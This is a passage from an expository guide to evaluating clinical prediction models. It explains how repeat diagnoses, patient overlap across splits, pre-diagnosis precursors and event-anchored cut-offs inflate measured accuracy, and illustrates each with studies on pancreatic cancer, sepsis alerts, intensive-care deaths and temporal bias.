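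Qwen3, a general-purpose language model, scored 47.0% on all diagnoses, higher than any of the seven models trained on hospital records, but only 2.8% on new diagnoses. CGL, one of the trained models, scored 39.0% on all diagnoses and 20.4% on new ones. The ranking reversed because Qwen3 had mostly been repeating diagnoses already in the patient's chart. Some drop is expected for every model, since only about six of the roughly 12 diagnoses in an average visit were new, which leaves fewer right answers to find, but that cannot explain the reversal.

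*Risk Horizons* (2026) reports a similar gap within one model. On MIMIC-IV, the model's recall (the share of the diagnoses patients received that it found) was 0.646 for diagnoses already in the patient's history and 0.084 for new ones.

Training can encourage this repetition. Once high blood pressure or diabetes enters a record, it tends to reappear at almost every visit, so a model can reduce its training error by copying old diagnoses forward. In *Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction*, Gao, Rajamohan and colleagues (2026) tried to counter this when training their model, RAVEN, on the records of about 1.29 million patients of a New York health system. They multiplied the weight of each diagnosis by a factor λ for every time it had already appeared, down to a fixed minimum. With λ = 0.5, a diagnosis already recorded three times would count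 one eighth as much as a new one.

They also introduced the *on-time ratio*. Among patients who developed a condition and were flagged by the model at some point, this is the share flagged no later than the first recorded diagnosis. For heart attacks, the ratio nearly doubled when they reduced λ from 1 (no down-weighting) to 0.25. But the usual summary measure of precision and recall, which also counted repeat diagnoses, tended to get worse, so a developer relying on it would have preferred the model that warned later.

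The benefit of down-weighting was smaller when Gao and colleagues scored only first diagnoses. Across seven diseases, the average AUROC for a first diagnosis within two years was 0.780 with down-weighting (λ = 0.5) and 0.772 without it, and the averages within five years were almost equal. On data from another hospital system, the model without down-weighting did best on four of six diseases. The evidence for changing training is therefore mixed, but there is strong evidence for scoring first diagnoses separately.

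Recent studies increasingly test only new diagnoses. Gao and colleagues removed every test example whose history already contained a code for the disease, including codes for the drugs they used to define it. Flamholz, Tracy and colleagues (2026), in *Patient foundation model for risk stratification in low-risk overweight patients*, also set out to test only new diagnoses, for 32 serious outcomes such as stroke, lung disease and several cancers. Their model had to predict the last six events of each patient's record. Removing patients who had one of these diagnoses both in those events and earlier in their history cut the test set from 106,510 patients to 63,901. Average recall on the rest was 10%. The model found 460 of 3,029 new cases of sleep apnoea and 45 of 1,827 new disturbances of heart rhythm. Random guessing, weighted by how common each diagnosis was, found 54 of the heart rhythm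 cases, but only 3% of those guesses were right, compared with 48% of the model's predictions.

### Choosing which question the test answers

Researchers have four main ways to deal with earlier instances, and each answers a different question.

**Dropping units with a past event** suits a claim about first events, such as finding people who will develop diabetes. In the example of 1,000 units, it leaves 900, of which 20 are cases, and the history-only baseline scores 0.5 on those 900 units. The result is less certain because there are far fewer cases.

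The rule for dropping units must use only what was known on the prediction date. The rule Flamholz and colleagues describe does not, because it removes patients with an earlier diagnosis only if that diagnosis came back. Applied to the 1,000 units, it would remove the 60 repeat cases and keep the 40 units that had the event earlier but not again. The history-only baseline would then flag 40 controls and no cases, giving an AUROC of 0.48. A model that had correctly learned that past events raise the risk would score worse because of it. Removing all 100 units with an earlier event avoids this.

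A record can also be too short to show that an event is the first. A patient who developed heart failure before joining a hospital system may have no entry for it until a later visit, and that entry then looks like a new diagnosis. Checking the earlier record for heart failure drugs as well as diagnoses catches some of these patients.

Related diagnoses can reveal almost as much about an outcome as an earlier instance of it. In *High-Throughput Machine Learning from Electronic Health Records*, Kleiman, Bennett and colleagues (2019) built models to predict the first entry of thousands of diagnosis codes. A model for a complication of diabetes could do well just by finding people with diabetes. For each outcome, they therefore looked for earlier diagnoses that at least 85% of the cases had, and required both cases and controls to have them. The model then has to predict which people with diabetes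 will develop the complication, which is closer to what a doctor treating diabetes needs to know. The search didn't identify pregnancy as a prerequisite for some pregnancy complications, so they added it by hand.

**Requiring an event-free period before entry** suits events from which a unit can recover, such as a war, an infection or an episode of depression, when the aim is to predict who will have a new episode after a period without one. Mueller and Rauh's ten years is one such period. Flamholz and colleagues used different periods for different conditions in a study of obesity. They excluded anyone who had ever had diabetes, cancer or end-stage kidney disease, but people who had had a heart attack or stroke only if it fell in the year before entry. They also required at least 12 months of insurance claims before entry, since an absence of events means little if nobody was recording them.

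The difficulty of the test depends on how long after a conflict new onsets are excluded. Mueller and Rauh recalculated the AUROC after removing onsets within a given number of months of the previous conflict. As they lengthened this period, the accuracy of predictions based on conflict history fell fastest, and beyond about 30 months predictions based on news alone were more accurate. Reporting results for several periods shows how much of a model's accuracy comes from recent conflicts.

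A developer can train one model on all the units and report its accuracy on first and repeat events separately. This uses all the training data and still shows which kind of event the accuracy comes from. The model may be worse at first events than one built for them, so a developer who cares mainly about first events should compare the two. The report should also give the number of first events, since a test set of 80 cases may include only 20.

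**Keeping the history and reporting the baseline beside the model.** History is a fair input when the model's users will have it and need to make decisions about every unit. A peacekeeping agency allocating troops has no reason to ignore last year's fighting. The model should then be judged by how much it adds to what its users already know. In the example, an AUROC of 0.86 would be impressive by itself but would add almost nothing to a baseline of 0.85.

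The full model should be compared with a strong baseline, one that includes how often the event has happened, how long ago and how severely. In Colombia and Indonesia, last year's outcome alone predicted hot spots poorly, while a detailed record of past violence nearly matched the full model. A developer who compared the full model only with last year's outcome would have credited hundreds of social and economic variables with accuracy that the record of past violence could provide on its own.

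History is also a fair input when the claim is about relapse, but then the test should include only units that have already had the event. Among the 100 such units in the example, a yes-or-no indicator of past events again scores 0.5, because its value is the same for all of them. The time since the last event may still separate units that will relapse from those that won't, and it is a better baseline.

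### Keeping each person's records on one side of the split

Repeat events create another problem when one person contributes several rows, such as one for each hospital visit. If the developer assigns rows to the training and test sets at random, the same person can appear in both. With three visits per person and 80% of visits in the training set, about 96% of test visits belong to someone who also has a visit in the training set.

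When a patient's visits are split between the training and test sets, the model can recognise the patient instead of learning about the disease. Suppose a woman with diabetes has three visits, two in the training set and one in the test set. Her date of birth, her height and an unusual combination of old diagnoses may be enough for a flexible model to match the third visit to the other two and repeat their label, even if her diabetes diagnosis is missing from the inputs. This matching doesn't work for new patients, so the test overstates the model's accuracy on them.

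The remedy is to put all of a person's data in the same set. Gao and colleagues divided their patients 70/15/15 between training, validation (used to choose settings) and testing, and Zhang and colleagues used 70/10/20. Gao and colleagues also resampled whole patients to calculate confidence intervals, because ten test examples from one patient carry less information than ten from different patients.

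Splitting by person does not remove the effect of history. The record of each patient in the test set still includes earlier diagnoses, and a model can repeat these without having seen the patient in training. The baseline in the example would still score 0.85 under a perfect split of the 1,000 units, because it needs no training. Zhang and colleagues split their data by patient, and their models still showed the large gaps between all diagnoses and new ones.

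Whether the same units, such as countries or patients, may appear in both the training and test data depends on where the model will be used. Mueller and Rauh used the same countries in both sets but separated the sets by time, which is appropriate because their model will go on forecasting for those countries. A hospital that wants to use a model on new patients needs to split the data by patient. If it also wants to know how the model will do next year, the test patients should come from a later period.

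Blattman and colleagues tried both kinds of split. When they trained on half of the places and tested on the other half, the AUROCs for predicting at least five incidents were 0.941 in Indonesia and 0.917 in Colombia, almost the same as when forecasting a year ahead. The models had therefore learned what hot spots have in common and had not just memorized particular places. But this split doesn't test forecasting, because the models trained on the same years they were tested on. Weather, disasters and commodity prices helped more with this split than in the year-ahead forecasts. The researchers suggest this is because the training data covered the full range of such shocks, which data from past years alone would not.

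## Truncating the record before the event

A test limited to first events can still be too easy, because people's records fill up with precursors such as scan orders shortly before a diagnosis. These entries have correct dates and pass a storage-time check, so a developer has to truncate the records before the event to find out how much of a model's accuracy depends on them.

### How precursors build up

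Placido, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *A deep learning algorithm to predict risk of pancreatic cancer*, used Danish hospital diagnoses from 1977 to 2018, including those of 23,985 people who developed pancreatic cancer. These people received about four diagnosis codes each (95,358 in total) in the last three months before the cancer diagnosis, compared with about one each in the three months before that and about 0.8 every three months in the half-year before that.

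Some of the late codes describe symptoms of the disease, such as jaundice and weight loss. Records that include tests and drugs also show how doctors responded, for example by ordering a scan. A few codes, such as one for a tumour of the digestive organs, are nearly the outcome itself under a vaguer name. Placido and colleagues estimated that jaundice, bile-duct disease, abdominal pain, weight loss and digestive tumours were among the codes that contributed most to their model's predictions in the last six months before diagnosis. Type 2 diabetes mattered more in predictions made further ahead.

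### The procedure

1. **Date the event.** The gap runs back from this date, so an error in the date moves the cut-off too. Official definitions of one condition can disagree about when it begins. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, applied three definitions to the same hospital stays. The median onset came 1.7 hours after arrival under one definition and 5.8 hours under another, partly because the definitions also picked out different patients.
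2. **Choose the gap.**
3. **Delete everything later than the cut-off.** This covers diagnoses, drugs, tests and visits alike. Features calculated from the record, such as the number of visits in the past year, have to be recalculated from what is left, or they will carry the deleted entries into the model.
4. **Treat the controls alike.** Delete everything after an assigned date in each control's record too. The choice of that date can itself distort the test. Placido and colleagues used only stretches of a control's record that ended at least two years before the record did, so that few controls would have a cancer nobody had found yet.
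5. **Retrain the model on the truncated records.** A model trained on full records may have learned to rely on scan orders, and will do worse without them than a model that never had them.
6. **Retest on truncated test records.**
7. **Repeat for several gaps,** and report the number of remaining cases with each result.

Steps 5 and 6 are easy to confuse, and published articles do not always make clear whether the researchers did both. Doing both steps, only step 5, only step 6, or neither measures different things.

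| Training records | Test records | What the AUROC measures |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | Accuracy with precursors available |
| Full | Truncated | How a model that may rely on precursors does before they appear |
| Truncated | Full | How a model trained for early prediction does on patients who may already have precursors |
| Truncated | Truncated | How a model trained for early prediction does early |

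Only the last row supports a claim that a model built for the purpose can predict the event that far ahead.

### One record at four gaps

Suppose a man is diagnosed with pancreatic cancer on 1 June 2025. His record has four earlier entries: diabetes in February 2023, weight loss in October 2024, a scan on 15 March 2025 and a neoplasm (tumour) of the digestive tract on 20 May 2025.

| Gap | Cut-off | Entries that survive |
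|---|---|---|
| None | 1 June 2025 | Diabetes, weight loss, scan, neoplasm |
| 3 months | 1 March 2025 | Diabetes, weight loss |
| 6 months | 1 December 2024 | Diabetes, weight loss |
| 12 months | 1 June 2024 | Diabetes |

Even with no gap, the developer deletes the diagnosis and everything after it. The neoplasm code remains, and because it comes only 12 days before the diagnosis, a model can predict the diagnosis almost from that code alone. A three-month gap removes both the code and the scan, which took place 78 days before the diagnosis. A two-month gap would have kept the scan.

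This man's record is the same with a three-month gap as with a six-month gap, so he cannot contribute to any difference in accuracy between the two. The 12-month gap also removes the weight loss. That entry may well have been an early symptom, but nobody acted on it for five months. A model that flagged him in October 2024 could have brought his diagnosis forward by more than half a year, but a test with a 12-month gap would not measure whether a model can do this.

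### Pancreatic cancer at gaps of 3, 6 and 12 months

Placido and colleagues trained models to predict whether pancreatic cancer would occur within 36 months. They then retrained the models without the diagnoses from the last months before the cancer. The table shows the best model for each gap.

| Gap | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.879 |
| 3 months | 0.843 |
| 6 months | 0.829 |
| 12 months | 0.827 |

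Most of the fall comes in the first three months, when the codes are densest, and almost none comes after six months. The article's abstract gives 0.83 for the three-month gap, which does not match the 0.843 in the results. When the researchers trained new models on the records of American veterans, the AUROC fell from 0.78 without a gap to 0.76 with three months removed.

The article leaves unclear whether the test records were truncated too. The researchers repeatedly describe the exclusion as a step in training, and write that they applied each trained model to the withheld test set. If the test records were complete, these figures belong in the third row of the table of combinations. A model trained without the last three months can still learn from older entries that abdominal pain raises the risk, and it will raise its risk estimate when the same code appears two weeks before a diagnosis.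 Its accuracy three months ahead would then probably be lower than 0.843.

A later study by several of the same researchers gives a reason to suspect this. In *Pancreatic cancer risk prediction using deep sequential modeling*, Zheng, Khan and colleagues (2025) extended the method to veterans' diagnoses and prescriptions, with 19,426 cases among about 15.9 million patients. They too describe a model trained with a three-month exclusion. Among the people who developed the cancer after the model ranked them in the 1,000 at highest risk per million, 37% developed it more than 100 days after the prediction, so 63% developed it within 100 days. If every test record had stopped three months before the diagnosis, that 63% would all have been diagnosed between about 90 and 100 days after the prediction. The test records probably ran closer to the diagnosis.

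Zheng and colleagues' main results are still useful for comparing inputs, because all three models used the same exclusion. The AUROC for cancer within 36 months was 0.789 with diagnoses alone, 0.763 with prescriptions alone and 0.822 with both. Zheng and colleagues call the late codes "quasi-symptoms" that a clinician could easily interpret, and report that models trained without the exclusion scored higher. With the exclusion, the most influential inputs were long-standing conditions and their drugs, such as high blood pressure, diabetes and the cholesterol drug simvastatin, along with acute pancreatitis.

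The fall in AUROC understates how much a gap would reduce a screening programme's accuracy. Placido and colleagues considered a programme that would follow the 1,000 people at highest risk out of a million. At the 36-month horizon, those 1,000 had 104.7 times the average risk when the model trained on all the data, and 47.6 times with a three-month gap. For cancer within 12 months in people aged 50 and over, precision fell from 0.32 to 0.07, or from about 320 true cases among the 1,000 to about 70. Jaundice or a digestive tumour puts a patient at the top of the ranking, where the programme selects its patients, but the AUROC averages over the whole ranking. Placido and colleagues use the 70 as a cautious estimate of how many people the programme would newly identify, since doctors might already be watching some of the 320.

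The test design probably also kept the fall in AUROC small. Each patient contributed many partial histories that ended at different points, so even without a gap, many predictions were made long before the cancer.

### A 12-month rule for heart failure

Even a long gap may leave some precursors in the record. Volpi e Silva, Nogueira-Pileggi and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the gap in heart failure*, built a model to predict the first heart-failure code in Brazil's public outpatient records. Doctors there must enter a diagnosis code to get most procedures authorised, so a code often records a suspicion. The researchers therefore deleted everything from the 12 months before each patient's first heart-failure code. They describe this rule only for cases, and say that the inputs for everyone came from 2018 to 2021. If the controls kept all four years, a patient diagnosed in January 2022 would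 have had almost a year less data than a control.

The model had an AUROC of 0.91 on the patients used to develop it and 0.89 on other patients. It had an AUROC of 0.84 in a smaller group that included 175 cases and was chosen so that about 2% of patients had heart failure. The lower base rate cannot explain that difference, but chance may explain part of it. The results do not include a model that kept the last 12 months of data, so they do not show how much removing those months lowered accuracy.

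One of the most influential inputs was still an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart. The researchers take this as a sign that the model learned clinically meaningful patterns. It also suggests that clinicians were already investigating many patients' hearts more than a year before the code appeared. For a disease that develops this slowly, dropping the last 12 months of data removes the final work-up but keeps tests ordered when clinicians first suspected the disease.

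### Deaths in intensive care: 48 hours or the whole stay

In a cohort test, a developer can cut the records of cases and controls alike at a fixed time after the start.

Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, did this for deaths in hospital, using two databases of intensive-care stays. They compared three ways to turn a record into a prediction. The first used all the internal values of a neural network trained on medical records. The second used a sparse autoencoder, another network that rewrites those values as a few active, easier-to-interpret features from a large set. The third and simplest only counted the entries of each type.

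| Method | eICU, 48 hours | eICU, full stay | MIMIC-IV, 48 hours | MIMIC-IV, full stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse features | 0.871 | 0.998 | 0.836 | 0.997 |
| All internal values | 0.880 | 0.967 | 0.914 | 0.975 |
| Counts of entries | 0.827 | 0.855 | 0.864 | 0.945 |

The researchers explain that the full-stay scores are so high because records from the end of a stay include orders for comfort care, the withdrawal of treatment and a dying patient's laboratory results. Some of the difference between the 48-hour and full-stay scores is legitimate, since doctors also know more about a patient after a week.

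The choice of window also changed which method looked best. On full stays, the sparse features ranked first in both databases. At 48 hours, they ranked second in eICU and did worse than counting entries in MIMIC-IV. A developer who compared methods on full stays would have chosen the one best at recognising deaths already under way.

### The Epic sepsis model before doctors suspect sepsis

Epic Systems, whose record software many American hospitals use, has a sepsis model that scores patients throughout their stay. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, note that Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for an early version, while an outside test found 0.63. The outside researchers attributed the disagreement partly to how each side dated sepsis. One of them said in Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*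 that the two sides differed on the "onset and timing of sepsis", which Epic had defined by billing codes alone.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, went further and asked whether the model could find sepsis before doctors did. They used 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 3,766 of them with sepsis. Nobody can observe when a doctor first suspects sepsis, so as a stand-in they used the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (lactate rises in the blood when tissues lack oxygen). In 84.8% of sepsis cases, one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria. For each stay, they took the model's highest score before a chosen moment.

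| Scores counted | AUROC | Share of cases flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, a press release about the study, gives 53% as its lowest figure instead of 47%. Both figures are in the study, but they use different cut-offs. The 53% is based on scores up to the blood-culture order, ignoring the other three orders. The 47% is based on scores up to whichever of the four orders came first, which is often earlier, since a lactate test was the first order in 47.1% of stays. The release also says the model correctly identified high-risk patients 87% of the time, but that figure is an AUROC.

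Kamran and colleagues did not retrain Epic's model, so their result describes how a finished product works early in a stay and does not show that early prediction is impossible. The fall in AUROC from 0.62 to 0.47 also has more than one cause. The median patient with sepsis had 79 laboratory and medication orders on record when they met the sepsis criteria, but only 22 at the first sign of treatment, so the model had much less information. To separate the effect of having less data from the effect of relying on doctors' orders, the researchers built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but not orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Roughly 0.09 of the Epic model's 0.15 fall may therefore come from predicting earlier with less data, and the rest from its reliance on what doctors had ordered.

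Epic did not dispute these figures in its reply. A spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that several organisations had studied the same model with different workflows, and had found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis and antibiotics given about 40 minutes sooner. These results concern patient outcomes and treatment times rather than predictive accuracy. An alert could speed up treatment even if a doctor already suspected sepsis, for example by prompting a nurse or pharmacist to act, but only for patients the model had flagged. Kamran and colleagues also cite another hospital study that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics.

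In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can tune on their own data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 for predictions made before patients met the sepsis criteria, and 0.80 to 0.90 for predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. On the same visits, the original model's AUROC was 0.65 to 0.84 for predictions made before patients met the criteria. As of August 2025, 95 organisations used the new version and more than 100 still used the old one.

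The new version therefore seems to depend much less on doctors' suspicions, but it was already sending alerts during the study, and these may have prompted some of the cultures and antibiotics that the definition of sepsis requires. Truncating at the first order also leaves a bias in how researchers compare cases and controls. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) found an AUROC of 0.86 for the new version when they used each patient's highest score, but 0.62 when they evaluated the scores hour by hour.

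Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem of alerts by running the new version silently on 198,494 visits. With the sepsis definition used to train it, its AUROC was 0.89, and this did not fall when they counted only scores from before the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotic. When they counted only scores from before the first lactate order, AUROC fell to 0.75, but the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across thresholds, rose from 0.24 to 0.38. Precision usually rises when cases make up a larger share of the sample, so the lactate cut-off probably changed which patients remained in the test, which would explain part of the fall in AUROC.

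### How to choose the gap

One way to choose a gap is to ask how long users need to act. If a hospital takes eight weeks to invite, scan and refer a patient, a warning four weeks before diagnosis comes too late, so the test should have a gap of at least eight weeks. For sepsis, a few hours may be enough. Wong and colleagues found that when the new Epic model correctly flagged a patient, the median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before doctors' first order, depending on the health system.

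The known course of the disease can also guide the choice of gap. A developer can count the entries in cases' records for each month before diagnosis and see when the count rises above its usual level. In the Danish records the surge was mostly in the last three months, and accuracy stopped falling once the gap reached six months. A gap of three to six months therefore removes most of the work-up for pancreatic cancer, but the heart-failure study suggests that 12 months is too short for heart failure.

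One model may need different gaps for different outcomes. Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues (2026), in *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, predicted eight groups of complications over two years from blood tests of patients with myeloma (a bone-marrow cancer) or ovarian cancer. They kept the inputs unchanged and created a gap by dropping any complication recorded in the first 30, 60, 90 or 180 days after the prediction date. With a 90-day gap, the AUROC for death was 0.696, compared with 0.697 without one. The AUROC for bacterial infections fell by 0.062, probably because blood tests just before an infection code often reflect an infection that has already started.

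Longer gaps also leave fewer cases. With a 180-day gap, only 41% to 51% of the positive cases remained for most complication groups, including infections and heart disease. Part of any fall in accuracy at a long gap may come from losing particular patients. Comparing gaps on the same cases, where possible, separates this effect from the loss of precursors.

Each case's record can also be cut at the point of suspicion, the first sign that a doctor was investigating, as in Kamran and colleagues' study. For the man with pancreatic cancer, that sign is probably the scan on 15 March 2025. Cutting just before it removes the scan and the neoplasm code but keeps the weight loss, which a 12-month gap would have deleted. This cut-off is better than any fixed gap for testing a claim that a model finds disease before doctors do.

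This depends, however, on choosing the right sign of suspicion. Yang and colleagues compare several signs. A note of concern in the record comes closest to the moment of suspicion, but doctors write such notes late or not at all. Orders for tests have clear times, but some hospitals order lactate tests routinely, without suspicion. Treatment usually starts after the doctor has decided what is wrong, and a diagnosis code can come days later. They advise choosing the sign before evaluating the model, then repeating the analysis with other plausible signs. Dutta and colleagues' different results for lactate and blood cultures show how much this choice can matter.

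### Are precursors legitimate evidence?

One objection to truncation is that it discards real information. A scan order does mean that cancer is more likely, and it is available when the model runs. Doctors notice a patient's pallor, pain and confusion, which the structured record captures poorly, and their orders reflect some of this. Yang and colleagues accept the objection. They cite a study of about 42.9 million hospital stays in which models that used only administrative data and the care team's activity, without laboratory results, vital signs or notes, performed nearly as well as models that used the full record.

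They answer that such orders are valid inputs for ranking patients whom doctors are already investigating, but that a claim of early warning needs the result from truncated data. The orders may also be missing when a hospital adopts a model built elsewhere. A small hospital that orders few lactate tests may lack the entries the model relies on, and it may be the hospital that most needs help recognising sepsis.

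Yang and colleagues also warn against treating the fall after truncation as the share of accuracy that came from doctors' judgement. Besides removing the orders, truncation changes which patients remain, how common the outcome is and how far ahead the model must predict. For example, the accuracy of Kamran and colleagues' simple model fell by 0.09 even though it used no orders. Deleting only the orders would not isolate doctors' judgement either, because a worried nurse also takes a patient's blood pressure more often, and those extra readings would remain in the record.

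Good performance before the first order doesn't show that a model recognises a disease before doctors do, since they may have been worried for hours without writing anything down. To test that stronger claim, Yang and colleagues propose an independent check of when the change became recognisable, in which clinicians would review the records of patients who did and did not go on to have the complication, seeing only what was available at each moment. In their example, the reviewers see only what was in the record by 06:00 on the third day after pancreatic surgery, and judge whether the patient has departed from normal recovery. The researchers can then compare the time of the model's alert with the time the reviewers first saw a problem and the time of the first order.

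## Why a cut-off counted back from the event can still inflate accuracy

Truncation removes the entries that pile up shortly before an event, but the developer still sets each cut-off by counting back from the event. In a test with a six-month gap, every case's record therefore ends exactly six months before diagnosis. On any given day in a clinic, some patients are two weeks from a diagnosis and others are eleven months away, and nobody knows which are which. A model can do well when every case is the same time from diagnosis and much worse on this mixture.

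### One marker, three tests

Suppose a marker enters the record exactly three months before an event and stays there, and controls, who never have the event, never get the marker. The model flags anyone who has it, so the false positive rate is 0 and the shortcut for yes-or-no predictors becomes (1 + T)/2, where T is the share of cases that have the marker on the prediction date.

| Test | Cases with the marker | AUROC |
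|---|---|---|
| Event-anchored, one-month gap | 100% | 1.0 |
| Cohort, events spread evenly over 12 months | 25% | 0.625 |
| Event-anchored, six-month gap | 0% | 0.5 |

The marker appears three months before the event, so with a one-month gap every case has it by the cut-off. With a six-month gap, the cut-off comes before the marker appears, and the model does no better than chance. In the cohort test, the developer scores everyone on 1 January and counts events over the following year. Only the quarter of cases whose event comes in January, February or March have the marker when they are scored.

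The marker is equally useful in all three tests. It gives three months' warning, which might be plenty for a doctor. The one-month gap makes it look like a perfect predictor of the coming year, while the six-month gap would lead a developer to discard it. A longer gap is therefore not always more cautious.

The cohort figure also depends on the chosen horizon. It would be 0.75 for events in the next six months and 1.0 for events in the next three. But a user can state the horizon in advance, without knowing how far a patient is from an event, which nobody can know at that point.

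### The same records under different dates

Sherman, Gurm and colleagues (2018), in *Leveraging Clinical Time-Series Data for Prediction*, measured the inflation on intensive-care records from MIMIC-III. They predicted death in hospital and, separately, whether a patient's blood potassium would be below the normal range within the next 12 hours. In the event-anchored version, they predicted death 24 hours before the patient died, or 24 hours before discharge if the patient survived, and low potassium 12 hours before each test. In the other version, they made the first prediction 12 hours after admission and repeated it at regular intervals.

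| Training | Testing | AUROC, death | AUROC, low potassium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event-anchored | Event-anchored | 0.963 | 0.897 |
| Event-anchored | Counted from admission | 0.831 | 0.740 |
| Counted from admission | Counted from admission | 0.882 | 0.829 |

The potassium comparison is cleaner because both scores come from the same model, which scored 0.897 on the event-anchored test and 0.740 on the realistic one. For death, the 0.963 comes from a model that made one prediction per patient, while the lower figures come from models that made many.

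Death is easy to predict in the event-anchored test because a patient who goes home tomorrow has much healthier readings than one who will die tomorrow. The inflation came from testing only that last day. When Sherman and colleagues tested the model at every 24-hour step back to admission, it did no better on the event-anchored test than on the realistic one.

The potassium figures on the realistic test may be somewhat too high. When no result was available at the end of the 12 hours, the researchers used the latest earlier result as the outcome, and some of those results were probably already among the model's inputs. This applies to both models on that test, so it doesn't explain why training from admission gave better results.

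Lauritsen and colleagues ran a similar comparison for sepsis on 19,976 admissions to Danish general wards, training and testing five algorithms in each of several designs. In the event-anchored design, the model predicted 12 hours before onset for cases and at a random time for controls. In the cohort design, it predicted sepsis over the next 12 hours, every six hours.

| Algorithm | AUROC, 12 hours before onset | AUROC, every six hours |
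|---|---|---|
| Extra trees | 0.906 | 0.566 |
| Random forest | 0.860 | 0.612 |
| LightGBM | 0.815 | 0.624 |
| XGBoost | 0.777 | 0.756 |
| Logistic regression | 0.752 | 0.703 |

The ranking of the algorithms almost reverses. A developer who chose an algorithm by the event-anchored test would have chosen the worst one for hourly or daily use on a ward. Unlike the models from the other designs, the event-anchored model had also learned that high oxygen saturation points to sepsis, which is medically wrong.

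In a third comparison, *Cohort vs case–control design for transformer-based prediction of asthma exacerbations*, Xie, Puttock and colleagues (2026) built both kinds of dataset from the records of adults with mild asthma at Kaiser Permanente, an American health system. For the cohort dataset, they picked one asthma visit per patient and predicted attacks over the following year. For the case–control dataset, they anchored each case on the attack. With the same inputs and the same type of neural network, the AUROC was 0.70 for the cohort design and 0.85 for the case–control design. The results barely changed in a second region.

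The researchers tested each model only on its own kind of data, so the difference of 0.15 mostly measures how much easier the event-anchored test was. It does not show which model would work better in a clinic. Precursors of the attack probably also contributed to the difference, since they describe no gap between the data and the attack.

### Childbirth, heart attacks and olive oil

Yuan, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues (2021) call the underlying problem *temporal bias* in their paper *Temporal bias in case-control design*. People move from healthy to diseased over some period, and a study that observes every case at the same distance from the event covers only one part of that period.

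To show how bad this can get, they predicted childbirth from American insurance claims. They chose it because its course is well known: claims contain very little about a delivery until nine or ten months beforehand, and a great deal after that. They took 30,000 women who gave birth between February and December 2015 and 30,000 who did not give birth that year, matched on age and postal code, and ran three designs:

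- They trained and tested on one month of claims, three months before the delivery or before a date assigned to the control.
- They trained on those same claims but tested on claims from January 2015.
- They trained and tested on the January claims.

The AUROC was highest when both training and testing counted back from delivery. It fell sharply when the same models were tested on the January claims. Models trained on January claims scored in between. This held for logistic regression and for a recurrent neural network, a more flexible model that reads events in order. The network beat logistic regression on the test that counted back from delivery but did worse on the January test, so the more flexible model had mainly become better at the unrealistic task.

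Leaving a three-month gap before delivery did not prevent inflated accuracy, because every case was about six months pregnant at the cut-off. In January, most women who would give birth in October, November or December were not yet pregnant or had only just conceived. The models trained by counting back from delivery confidently scored these women as controls. Their January claims could not have identified them, and the models trained on January claims gave them suitably uncertain scores.

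Yuan and colleagues also examined a reported link between heart attacks and lipoprotein(a), a protein in the blood. INTERHEART, a large international study, had measured the protein in heart-attack patients only when they arrived in hospital. Yuan and colleagues simulated what a study that measured people at random times beforehand would have found. No earlier measurements existed, so they assumed a healthy starting value for each patient and a curve from that value to the one measured in hospital. With gradual curves, the link shrank to between 17% and 64% of its reported size. The link kept 98% or more of its reported size only if the protein jumped to its final level in the first hundredth of the period.

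The simulation shows how large the bias would be if the protein rises before a heart attack, but it cannot show that the rise happens, because its invented starting values assume it. Levels of the protein also depend partly on inheritance. Yuan and colleagues therefore checked 7,128 real patients with repeated measurements. Levels within a person typically varied by 12 mg/dl around an average of 49. Compared with using a random reading, using each patient's lowest reading cut the link to 52% of its size, and using the highest raised it to 137%. The timing of the measurement therefore matters a good deal, but these fluctuations don't show that levels rise before a heart attack.

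A Spanish study asked heart-attack patients and controls about their diets over the past year and found that those who ate the most olive oil had fewer heart attacks. An Italian study that covered two years did not find this. In their last example, Yuan and colleagues simulated both kinds of study using long-running American data on nurses' diets, which included 3,188 heart attacks. The simulated studies that looked back one year reproduced the protective effect, but only 41% of those that looked back two years found a statistically significant one. The disagreement may therefore be due more to how far back each team looked than to differences between Spain and Italy, though the simulation cannot show whether olive oil prevents heart attacks.

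Looking back from the event can also hide early signs, as the six-month gap did in the marker example. The researchers who first described Lyme disease in 1976 started from patients who already had arthritis. They identified the ring-shaped rash that comes before the arthritis, but not the tick bite that causes the rash.

### Controls have no event to count back from

The date that a developer makes up for each control can give away the answer.

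For controls, one common choice is to count back from the end of the record. Jin, Guo and colleagues (2025) did this in *PANCDetect*, with a model of pancreatic cancer trained on insurance claims that included 113,518 cases and five controls for each case. They deleted the N months before each case's diagnosis and the last N months of each control's observation. The AUROC was 0.812 with a gap of six months and 0.735 with a gap of 60. They designed this partly to correct the work of Placido and colleagues, whose model, they argue, could learn from events just before the diagnosis.

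Cutting both groups back by the same number of months can leave records of different lengths, because the months are counted from different kinds of end point. A case's record stops at a diagnosis, which can come early in the person's time in the database. A control's record stops because the person left the insurer or died, or because data collection ended. If 80% of cases and 30% of controls had less than two years of record left after the cut, a model using only whether a record was shorter than two years would have an AUROC of (1 + 0.80 − 0.30)/2 = 0.75.

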